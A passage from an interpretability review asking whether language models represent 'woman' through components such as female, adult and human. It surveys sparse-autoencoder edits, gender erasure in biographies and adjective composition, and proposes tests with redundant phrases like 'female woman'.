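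A prompt about China's capital gave one module for China and another for capital cities. The researchers set one module's latents to zero and raised another's by a proportion of their highest recorded activation. Replacing China with Nigeria changed the answer from "Beijing" to "Abuja". Replacing capital with language changed it to "Chinese", and making both replacements gave "English". The table shows how often the model gave the intended answer:

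| Task | Concept replaced | Relation replaced | Both replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, currency and language of 10 countries | 96% | 93% | 90% |
| Spanish, French and German translations of 11 words | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalised form and first letter of 8 verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% |

If the two replacements succeeded independently, both should work for about 89% of the country questions (0.96 × 0.93), and the observed rate was 90%. For translations, the same calculation gives 74%, but the observed rate was 64%, which suggests that the two replacements interfere somewhat. Editing only the most influential latent for each country or relation worked on 83% of the country questions for either replacement alone and 75% for both together, so the rest of the module also contributes.

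The side effects of switching off a module varied by task. With a country module off, the model still correctly answered every verb question and every country question about other pairs, and its translation accuracy was 93%. Switching off verb modules lowered accuracy on all three tasks to between 63% and 73%.

The researchers chose the modules by hand, partly based on the effects of switching them off, and tuned the strength of the edits, so this wasn't a blind test. The final test used new wording but the same countries and words. Some modules also didn't represent what they seemed to. When the researchers switched to the "sink" module in past-tense questions, the model answered "sought" and "slid", so that module may have represented words that begin with S.

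For word meanings, the larger problem is that a module for China stands for the whole country. Exchanging it for Nigeria is like replacing the whole word "woman" with "filly". The result shows that the model keeps a word separate from the question about it, but not that it divides the word into parts. The past tense is the closest thing here to a component, since "broke" combines "break" with past, but switching a question to the past tense never worked. Deng and colleagues suspect that attention handles this relation. They also tried questions about animal taxonomy, which would have been more useful for "mare", but the model couldn't answer them reliably enough.

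Switching latents off completely may also be too crude. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, compared the most active latents for four parts of speech in an SAE for Gemma-2-2B. About 18% were common to all four, compared with about 38% of the model's own neurons. Their remedy multiplies an activation by

1 − (probability that this activation came from the target concept)

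so an activation typical of the target shrinks nearly to zero, and one typical of other concepts hardly changes. With this method, editing latents was more selective than editing the model's neurons in 38 of 40 comparisons. With complete switching-off, it was more selective in only 19.

One measure of selectivity subtracts the average loss of accuracy on other concepts from the loss on the target. A loss of 60 points on the target and 20 on the others therefore scores the same as a loss of 40 on the target and none on the others. A test of "woman" should therefore report the success rate and the side-effect rate separately.

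### Taking gender out of biographies

The longest series of experiments on removing gender from a model's vectors uses the dataset from *Bias in Bios* (2019), in which De-Arteaga and colleagues labelled each of about 400,000 short biographies with one of 28 professions and a binary gender. A classifier has to predict the profession, preferably without relying on gender.

Deleting the words that state gender doesn't remove all the information about gender from a biography. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted such words from 42,000 biographies, with equal numbers of men and women in each of 21 occupations, and their classifiers still predicted gender better than chance. In *TaCo* (2023), the language model RoBERTa predicted gender with 99% accuracy from the original biographies and 90% after the deletion. Some of that 90% may come from inferring gender from a person's profession, which De-Arteaga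 and colleagues' balanced sample rules out.

*LEACE* (2023) edited the vectors in the last layer of the language model BERT so that no linear classifier could recover gender from them. Before the edit, the more women a profession had, the more reliably a profession classifier recognised its women relative to its men (correlation 0.867). Afterwards, the correlation was 0.392. The classifier had therefore been using gender, and something associated with gender remained after the edit.

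Removing gender from the representations leaves most information about profession intact. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (2022), the accuracy of profession prediction fell only from 76.93% to 74.19%, and the paper concludes that most information about profession is separate from gender. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) used a stricter check, with three further kinds of nonlinear probe. These probes predicted gender at most 3.1 points better than always guessing the more common gender, while accuracy on professions was between 73.3% and 75.4%.

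These small losses are hard to interpret as side-effect rates. If most nurses in the data are women, gender helps identify nurses, so removing gender and nothing else should still lower accuracy somewhat. But a profession's vocabulary is such a strong clue that a classifier could lose a lot of other information and still do well. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) had to give a quarter of the training biographies the wrong profession before gender was as useful a clue as vocabulary.

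SAE latents allow more targeted removal. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) introduced a method in which a person inspects the latents that influence the profession classifier and switches off those that look irrelevant. Some of the influential latents responded to medical or academic terms, and others to "he" or to female names. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) repeated the procedure with automatically chosen latents, and switching them off reduced the classifier's dependence on gender more than any other step.

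A benchmark based on this method, called spurious correlation removal, is less trustworthy. Chanin found that at its usual setting of ten switched-off latents, two of four SAEs scored worse as training went on. On artificial data with known directions, better SAEs tended to score lower when the benchmark switched off many latents.

The biographies give useful but indirect evidence on the question about "woman". A vector that summarises a whole biography can lose most of its information about gender and keep its information about profession. But the biography contains separate words for the two, such as "she" and "surgeon". Similarly, a latent that detects "he" is no evidence that "stallion" has a male part.

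### Side effects between related meanings

The directions for two properties can overlap because the properties occur together in text. If the directions for female and soft have a cosine of 0.3, moving a vector by 0.35 along the first also moves it by 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.105 along the second. This happens even if no later layer mixes the properties.

In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline measured how moving a word along one scale of meaning affects its position on others. They asked three Gemma 3 models questions such as whether "winter" is more kind or cruel, then moved the word's static vector along the direction for another scale, such as beautiful to ugly. They moved each vector by 35% of its length, then restored its original length. Making "winter" more beautiful also made the model more likely to call it kind. Across 28 scales, these side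 effects grew with the cosine between the two directions. For the most closely aligned pairs in the smallest model, they averaged about 10 percentage points.

Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, found the same pattern in the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 70B. They edited the models only at the positions of the rated word, so the change had to pass through later layers to reach the answer. Side effects were much smaller in the 70B model, but this doesn't show that the edits were more selective, because the intended effects were also about ten times smaller.

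A researcher who knows about an overlap can remove it. If *g* is a direction of length one for soft, then

*f*′ = *f* − (*f*·*g*) *g*

is at right angles to *g*, and an edit along *f*′ leaves the reading for soft unchanged. This protects only the properties on the researcher's list. It may also discard part of what the model uses for female. Whitening, which reduces such overlaps throughout the space, lowered the agreement between the models' directions and people's ratings by about 20% in the 2025 study. Kozlowski and his co-authors take this as evidence that the overlaps reflect meaning rather than noise.

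That makes some side effects legitimate. If a model rates "man" as harder than "woman", an edit that turns "woman" into "man" should raise that rating. The right comparison for such associations is the model's rating of the real word "man". Age and species are better tests of separation because "man" and "woman" don't differ in either.

A measuring tool can also miss side effects. In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026), people rated text steered towards disgust as angrier too, but an automatic emotion classifier's scores for emotions other than the target mostly stayed level or fell.

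### Edits that are too large or don't last

Huang and colleagues point out that most conceivable edits give a vector values that no input would produce. A model's answers after such an edit are little evidence of how it normally handles "woman". Kozlowski and Boutyline chose edits of 33% of the vector's length because, in trials, edits of that size changed the answers without making them incoherent. This is a practical limit, not one based on the values that real text produces. Copying the reading from "colt" is safer because that value does occur in real text, but its combination with the rest of "woman" may still be unusual.

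The researcher can check for this by increasing the edit in small steps. If the pronoun changes only when the edit is several times the normal distance between male and female words, that is weak evidence for a component. Copying the reading from "filly" into "woman" is another useful control, because both words are female and nothing should change. Fereidouni and colleagues also measure perplexity, which rises when a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. This can reveal general damage that questions about age and species would miss.

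An edit can also fail because the model has the same information elsewhere. Attention may already have copied the woman's sex to the position of "lowered", or an earlier "she" may supply it again. Later layers could also recover it from what is left of the vector, just as probes still distinguished nouns from verbs after Houghton and colleagues removed the general direction between them. Similarly, when Deng and colleagues replaced the language module with the one for currency, "Chinese" was still among the model's top answers.

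Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, studied how GPT-2 Small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They described the output of each attention head, a unit that moves information between positions, as the sum of an average and three labelled vectors, for the recipient's name, the giver's name and the order of the names. To change a name, they subtracted its vector and added another name's. They edited all the heads with the same job together because this had a stronger effect than editing one head. Some sparse autoencoders trained on similar sentences allowed edits about as effective as those made with the labelled vectors.

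The equivalent test for "woman" is to edit one layer at a time, then repeat each edit at that layer and every later one. If only the repeated edit changes the pronoun, later layers were probably restoring the female part. If neither does, the model may not use the direction, or it may have taken the information from another position. Repeating the edit at the later positions can distinguish these explanations, but each extra edit can also disturb age and species, so the side-effect rate has to be measured again.

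## Testing redundant phrases

On the classical view, "female woman" is redundant because "woman" already contains the component female, while "tall woman" is informative because "woman" doesn't contain tall. If a language model builds its vector for "woman" from similar components, adding "female" should affect that vector differently from adding "tall". Researchers can test this by changing the text instead of editing the vector, which avoids creating values that no real sentence would produce.

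### How Katz and Fodor's rule handles repeated markers

Katz and Fodor give a rule for attaching a modifier to a noun. It starts from one sense of each word:

noun: (*a*₁) → (*a*₂) → … → (*a*ₙ) → [1]

modifier: (*b*₁) → (*b*₂) → … → (*b*ₘ) → [2]

Besides its markers and distinguisher, the modifier has a selection restriction, a condition that the noun must meet. "Spinster" used as a modifier requires a noun with the marker (Human), so "spinster insecticide" has no reading. If the noun meets the condition, the rule lists the noun's markers, then the modifier's markers, leaving out any the noun already has, and then both distinguishers. If the two distinguishers are identical, it keeps only one.

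In "spinster aunt", both words contain (Human) and (Female). The combined entry lists each of these once, and "spinster" adds only (Adult) and [who has never married]. Katz explains in a footnote in *The Nature of a Semantic Theory* that a second (Human) or (Female) would add no information. In "unmarried bachelor", the extreme case, the rule deletes everything in the modifier.

"Unmarried bachelor" works less well as an example than it seems to, because the rule deletes only exact copies and the distinguisher in "bachelor" is [who has never married]. A divorced man is unmarried but has been married, so an accurate entry for "unmarried" wouldn't match. "Female woman" avoids this problem because both words would have the marker (Female).

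The rule does not treat "male woman" as a special case. Unless the entry for "male" has a restriction that excludes female nouns, the combined entry contains both (Male) and (Female). The theory can treat the phrase as a contradiction only if it also states that these markers are incompatible.

A phrase can be redundant even if the repeated component isn't deleted. An entry that lists (Female) twice would describe the same people as an entry that lists it once. A model could therefore represent female twice as strongly in "female woman" as in "woman" and still treat the phrase as a description of any woman.

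### Addition, union and thresholds

Suppose that "woman" has the value 1 on a coordinate for female, and that the adjective "female" also contributes 1. The result for "female woman" depends on how the model combines them:

- Addition gives 1 + 1 = 2.
- Set union gives 1, because a set either contains female or doesn't. This is closest to Katz and Fodor's rule.
- A half-space condition, such as "at least 0.5" in Xiong's account of concepts as regions, changes nothing, because "woman" already meets it.

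These rules can be compatible. A model could add the two contributions, giving the vector a value of 2, while its later layers respond only to whether the total is at least 0.5. An experiment that measures only the vector can't rule this out.

The choice of measure can also make addition look like union. Xiong has a graded version of the condition, in which the probability that a word has an attribute is

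1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*r* − *τ*)))

where *r* is the word's reading along the attribute's direction, *τ* is the threshold and *α* sets how sharply the probability rises. With *τ* = 0.5 and *α* = 4, a reading of 0 gives a probability of 0.12, a reading of 1 gives 0.88, and a reading of 2 gives 0.998. Adding "female" to a neutral noun therefore raises the probability by 0.76, while adding it to "woman" raises it by only 0.12, although the reading rises by 1 both times. Many linear probes report a probability of this kind. A researcher who wants to distinguish addition from union should use the reading itself.

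### What adjectives do to a noun's latents

*Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) reports the closest existing experiment, which uses ordinary adjectives. It tests whether the latents of a sparse autoencoder combine like a set. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the latents active on "shovel" should stay active on "yellow shovel", and some latents for yellow should join them.

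They first confirmed that an SAE can behave this way. They made artificial vectors by adding nearly perpendicular directions, trained SAEs on them, and compared the latents for a pair of features with the latents for each feature alone. The sets mostly matched, with scores typically between 0.8 and 1.0, but SAEs with far too few latents did poorly.

For the main experiment, they chose 200 nouns by hand, with five adjectives for each, mostly for properties such as colour, size and condition. They put each noun into the sentence "This is a ___." and added the adjectives one at a time. At every stage they recorded which latents were active at the noun itself. Their main measure is

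lost-latent rate = (latents active on the bare noun but not after adding adjectives) / (latents active on the bare noun)

If 50 latents are active on "shovel" and 30 of them are still active in "yellow shovel", the loss rate is 40%. On the set view, it should be close to zero. The actual rates were typically between 20% and 60%. They rose by roughly 20 percentage points from the first adjective to the fifth, with most of the rise coming early. They were also higher in later layers, where a single adjective removed about half of the noun's latents. The pattern was similar across Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters, GPT-2 Small, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

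Bolik and colleagues checked whether the missing latents had been active earlier in the same run. They took the SAE from the layer where a latent was missing and applied it to the vectors from all earlier layers. In the middle layers of Gemma 3 270M, about 60% of the missing latents had been active at an earlier layer, usually on the noun itself. The proportion was lower in the early and later layers. The model may already have used these latents by the time they disappear. But an SAE trained on one layer can give inaccurate results on vectors from another, so this check is only suggestive.

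They also looked at each lost latent's value before the SAE applies its cutoff. A strongly negative value means the noun's vector points away from what the latent detects, while a value near zero means it hardly points either way. Among the lost latents in Gemma 3 270M that had been active earlier, around 80% were near zero at the noun and few were negative. So the adjective had mostly removed what these latents detect, without pushing the vector in the opposite direction. Lost latents that had never been active earlier showed no such simple pattern.

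In Mistral 7B, by contrast, nearly all the lost latents had negative values. Its SAE has no learned cutoff, so the researchers defined "near zero" using a fixed limit of 0.1, which may explain some of the difference. In GPT-2 Small, neither group included many of the lost latents, probably because its TopK SAE can drop a latent with a positive value in favor of a stronger one.

Interference may explain the losses. Latent directions overlap, so adding a direction for yellow may reduce the reading for something unrelated. To test this, Bolik and colleagues added up to 2,000 random latent directions to the noun's vector and scaled the total to the vector's length. In the Gemma models, adding positive amounts produced losses as large as those from real adjectives in some layers, mainly early and middle ones. But real adjectives caused their largest losses in later layers. In the other three models,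 positive and negative additions both caused heavy losses, even though real adjectives had about the same effect there as in Gemma. Interference therefore probably contributes, but it doesn't explain the pattern across layers and models.

Absorption is another possible explanation for the losses, since a specific latent, such as one for yellow tools, might activate instead of a general one for tools. Bolik and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete too, because Matryoshka SAEs, which reduce absorption, showed much the same losses as other kinds. However, they used only Matryoshka SAEs for Gemma and used the other kinds only for other models. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the SAE from the effect of the model, and absorption may be responsible for more of the loss than they think.

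The losses may also be weaker evidence against composition than they appear, because of two features of the measure. First, the rate counts a barely active latent the same as a strongly active one. Second, the noun comes directly after "a" in the bare sentence but after an adjective in all the others. A latent that responds to nouns directly after an article should switch off when the first adjective is added, whatever the adjective means. The losses partly fit this explanation, since the first adjective removed the most latents. But later adjectives removed some too, so the change in position can't explain all the losses.

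The same paper reports that the overlap between a category's latents and its members' latents was essentially unrelated to people's judgments of how typical those members are.

Nearly all the adjectives were informative, so the experiment tests composition, not redundancy. Its main lesson for "female woman" is that the effect of "female" needs a baseline, such as the effect of "tall". If "female" removes 40% of the latents on "woman", that may not be strong evidence against deletion of a repeated component, because "tall" might remove 40% as well.

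### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to have tested how a language model's vectors represent phrases like "female woman", although a small one could easily have escaped notice. The basic design needs only five phrases. The table shows what the three rules predict if "doctor" has the value 0 for female and "male" contributes −1:

| Phrase | Addition | Set union | Half-space |
|---|---|---|---|
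| woman | 1 | contains female | meets the condition for female |
| female woman | 2 | no change | no change |
| tall woman | 1 | gains tall | also meets the condition for tall |
| female doctor | 1 | contains female | meets the condition for female |
| male woman | 0 | contains female and male | no vector qualifies, if male and female are opposites |

"Tall woman" shows how the vector at "woman" changes when any adjective comes before it. "Female doctor" shows what "female" does when it is informative. "Male woman" shows whether a gender adjective can change the vector at "woman". Without "male woman", a researcher who found no change in "female woman" couldn't tell whether the vector stayed the same because "female" was redundant or because the model didn't use the adjective.

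The exact values in the table are too much to expect from a real model. Attention may bring only part of "female" to the position of "woman", so addition might give 1.3 instead of 2. A better test compares how much the adjective does for each noun. If *r* is the reading for female at the noun, and "tall doctor" joins the list, then

redundancy effect = [*r*(female doctor) − *r*(tall doctor)] − [*r*(female woman) − *r*(tall woman)]

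Addition predicts a redundancy effect of zero, because "female" should raise the readings for both nouns by the same amount. Union predicts that "female" adds nothing to "woman", so the effect equals the whole rise for "doctor". For example, suppose the readings are 0.1 for "tall doctor", 0.7 for "female doctor", 1.0 for "tall woman" and 1.1 for "female woman". Then "female" adds 0.6 to "doctor" and only 0.1 to "woman", which gives a redundancy effect of 0.5, or 83% of the largest possible effect (0.6).

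In a crossed design, this is an interaction between the adjective and the noun. A componential theory with a deletion rule requires this interaction, although interactions normally count against the additive claim. A model that passed every test of additivity would fail to delete repeated components.

A small redundancy effect can appear even if the model only adds components and never deletes any, because transformers rescale each vector before most computations. Suppose the vector for "woman" has a female component of 1 and a perpendicular component of 3 for everything else. After rescaling, its female component is 1/√10, or 0.32. Adding another 1 for female raises this to 2/√13, or 0.55, an increase of 0.24. If "doctor" has 0 for female and 3 for everything else, the same addition raises its rescaled female component from 0 to 0.32. The increase for "woman" is therefore about a quarter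 smaller. A convincing result would need a reduction well above a quarter, or measurements taken before the rescaling.

The direction for female shouldn't come from phrases that contain the word "female", because the measure might then detect the word itself. A second measure is which latents are active at the noun. If the model deletes repeated components, adding "female" to "woman" should activate fewer new latents than adding "tall". Absorption can distort this comparison, because a general latent for female may be inactive on "woman" alone and become active only when the adjective adds to the reading, which would look like new information.

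A third measure compares the probabilities the model assigns to "her" and "his" after "The female woman lowered". The probability of "her" may already be 99% after "The woman lowered", so it can barely rise, and it's better to use the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. If adding "female" raises the ratio from 99:1 to 999:1, the logarithm increases clearly, although the probability of "her" rises by less than one percentage point.

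Two nouns are also far too few. English has many pairs in which one noun specifies sex and the other doesn't:

| Redundant | Informative |
|---|---|
| female sister | female sibling |
| female mother | female parent |
| female mare | female horse |
| male uncle | male cousin |
| male rooster | male chicken |

These pairs would test whether the effect is general, and "female mare" is particularly useful. If adding "female" changes the representations of "woman", "mother" and "mare" only a little but those of "doctor", "parent" and "horse" a lot, that would be evidence that the same component recurs in all three redundant phrases.

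### Rarity, contrast and word order

"Female woman" is redundant, but it's also much rarer than "female doctor", and a model may process any unexpected combination differently. Researchers can measure how unexpected the phrase is from the probability that the model gives to "woman" after "female", then compare it with informative phrases that are equally unlikely.

Researchers can also use common redundant phrases, such as "adult woman" and "young girl". But these phrases are probably common because speakers find them useful. People also use "girl" for adults, so "young girl" usually refers to someone younger than "girl" alone might. Such phrases are therefore less redundant than the traditional table implies, and no selection of examples will perfectly separate rarity from redundancy. With several hundred phrases, a statistical model could estimate the effect of each property.

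Low probability is a poor sign of redundancy. The philosopher Paul Grice proposed that cooperative speakers don't give more information than the situation requires. If people always followed this principle, they would almost never write a sentence that the preceding text already implies. *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024) estimated that such sentences should make up at most about one in 100,000, but found at least about one in 1,000. Writers repeat themselves, summarise, and spell out the conclusion of an argument. The study also found that implied continuations tend to be more likely than others, the opposite of the expected result. These results concern whole sentences, and redundant adjectives may well be rarer. Still, they show that training on real text does not generally teach a model to treat redundancy as an error.

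Readers may also look for a reason for the adjective. *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly* (2021) points out that an adjective before a noun usually narrows what the noun refers to, so "white rabbits" refers to only some rabbits. Likewise, "female woman" suggests a contrast with women who aren't female. Some writers use "woman" for a person's gender and "female" for biological sex, so the adjective is informative in their texts. A model trained on such texts may move the vector at "woman" towards biology or debates about gender, even if the vector's reading for female stays the same.

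This explanation predicts a change in other directions, so the researcher should measure the whole difference between "female woman" and "tall woman", not just the part along the female direction. Animal words also help here, because hardly anyone contrasts female mares with other mares. An effect that appears in "female woman" but not in "female mare" therefore probably comes from an implied contrast.

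Word order creates a more basic difficulty for the comparison with Katz and Fodor. Their rule applies to both words together and deletes the repeated component from the modifier. In a model that processes text from left to right, the vectors at "female" are exactly the same in "The female woman" and "The female doctor", so the model can't delete anything from "female". It can only add less of the repeated component at "woman", or remove the excess at a later layer or position.

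The researcher can reverse the order by using "The woman is female" and "The doctor is female". The adjective then can't affect the vector at the noun, so any effect of redundancy has to appear at "female" or afterwards. If the deletion reflects the meanings of the words, it should appear in both orders. If it appears only when the adjective comes first, it more likely comes from how the model builds noun phrases.

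Redundant information may also change where a model holds a property, rather than how strongly. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) reports this for singular and plural subjects in BERT, a model that reads in both directions. When only the subject showed its number, BERT's choice of verb form depended on the vector at the subject. When another verb in the sentence also agreed with the subject, changing the number at the subject, or at both the subject and that verb, had no effect on BERT's choice. BERT had spread the information beyond those two positions.

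In "The female woman lowered", a later layer could get the information about sex that it needs to predict "her" from either "female" or "woman". An edit that changes the prediction from "her" to "his" after "The tall woman lowered" might therefore fail after "The female woman lowered", even if "female" hadn't strengthened the component in "woman". To check, the researcher would edit the position of "woman" alone, then "female" alone, then both, then every position up to the prediction.

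### From "adult female human" to "woman"

A componential analysis also has implications for phrases with no redundant words. If "woman" means adult, female and human, a model that combines those three words should produce a representation close to that of "woman".

Models are good at the general task of supplying a word for a description. Xu and colleagues found that LLaMA3-70B gave exactly the right word 79.5% of the time with one worked example in the prompt and 89.5% with 24. Further examples hardly helped. They found similar trends in 66 other models, and larger models generally did better.

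The researchers also tested whether the model merely copies answers from the prompt. They included a worked example that paired the description the model had to name with a wrong label, such as a random word or a capital letter. When this was the only example, the model repeated the wrong label. As they added correct examples for other concepts, the model increasingly gave the right word. It could therefore infer what the description meant even when the prompt mislabeled it.

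This is good evidence that models can get from a description to a concept, but much weaker evidence that the concept has the parts named in the description. "Adult female human" is a standard dictionary definition of "woman", so a model may have learned to associate the whole phrase with the word. It could also use the phrase to find a word that it stores as a single unit.

Changing one word of the description at a time would be a better test. "Adult female human" becomes "young female human", "adult male human" or "adult female horse", and the answers should become "girl", "man" and "mare". If the change in the vector from "adult female human" to "young female human" is nearly parallel to the change from "woman" to "girl", the description and the word share a component for age. The vectors for the single words must come from ordinary sentences, not descriptions.

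Word order provides another check. If the model simply pools the components, "adult female human" and "female adult human" should give the same result, because a set has no order. Xu and colleagues found that scrambling the words of a description affected the model's answers, but many descriptions depend on order. For example, "a tool that cuts wood" means something different from "wood that cuts a tool". Their result shows that the model uses grammar when the meaning depends on it, but leaves open what the model does with a plain list of properties.

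The same task can test redundancy. "Adult female human" and "adult female human who is female" describe the same people. If the model removes the repetition, it should predict "woman" with about the same probability for both, and the vectors it uses to make the predictions should be close together. "Adult female human who is tall" is the baseline, because it has the same form as the repeated description but adds a property. If the model only adds meanings together, the repeated description might favour words more strongly associated with femininity, such as "lady", over "woman".

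### Modifiers that are redundant only in a scene

"Female" is redundant in "female woman" in any scene, but most of the unnecessary modifiers people use are redundant only in a particular scene. *When redundancy is useful* (Degen, Hawkins and colleagues, 2019) studies how speakers pick out an object among others. If a scene contains only one small pin, "the small pin" is enough, yet speakers often say "the small blue pin". The colour isn't needed to identify the pin, but it still says something about it that the word "pin" doesn't.

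Speakers add unnecessary colours much more often than unnecessary sizes. Degen and colleagues explain this with a model of a speaker who weighs how well a phrase identifies the object against the effort of saying it. The probability that a listener chooses object *o* after hearing phrase *u* is

*P*(*o* | *u*) = *L*(*u*, *o*) / (sum of *L*(*u*, *o*′) over all objects *o*′ in the scene)

where *L* measures how well the phrase fits the object. If every phrase either fits or doesn't, *L* is always 1 or 0, and "blue" can't improve on "small" once "small" picks out a single object. Their proposal is to let phrases fit to a degree. Whether something is small is often unclear, while its colour usually isn't.

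Suppose that "small" fits small objects to degree 0.8 and large ones to degree 0.2, that "blue" fits blue objects to degree 0.99 and others to degree 0.01, and that the degrees multiply when a phrase contains both words. The target is a small blue pin:

| Other pins in the scene | Shorter phrase | Chance of success | "Small blue" |
|---|---|---|---|
| one big blue, one big red | "small" | 67% | 80% |
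| one small red, one big red | "blue" | 98% | 99% |

Adding the colour helps a good deal in the first scene, so on this account it is worth the extra word. Adding the size hardly helps in the second. The same reasoning explains why people so rarely say "female woman". If "woman" already separates the women in a scene from the men almost perfectly, adding "female" hardly helps.

An experiment on language models should test the two kinds of redundancy separately. Katz and Fodor's rule deletes "female" from "female woman" but keeps "blue" in "small blue pin", even when the colour isn't needed to find the pin. A componential theory therefore predicts that "blue" has its usual effect on the vector at "pin". If the effect is smaller when the earlier text makes the colour unnecessary, the reduction comes mainly from what the reader already knows, not from the meaning of "pin".

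Typical properties fall between the two kinds. Degen and colleagues describe earlier findings that speakers never say "the yellow banana" when there's no other banana in the scene, sometimes say "the brown banana", and almost always say "the blue banana". People expect a banana to be yellow, but yellow isn't part of the definition, because a blue banana is still a banana. Similarly, most nurses are women, so a model may already have a high reading for female at "nurse", yet "female nurse" isn't redundant.

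These cases are the most demanding control for "female woman". Researchers can compare how much adding "yellow" shifts the representations of "banana" and "shovel", and how much adding "female" shifts those of "woman", "nurse" and "doctor". If a shared component is deleted, the shift for "woman" should differ sharply from the shifts for the other two nouns. But if "female" shifts each noun less the higher its reading for female already is, and "yellow" hardly shifts "banana", then expectation is enough to explain the result. The small effect on "woman" would then not be evidence that female is part of the word's meaning.
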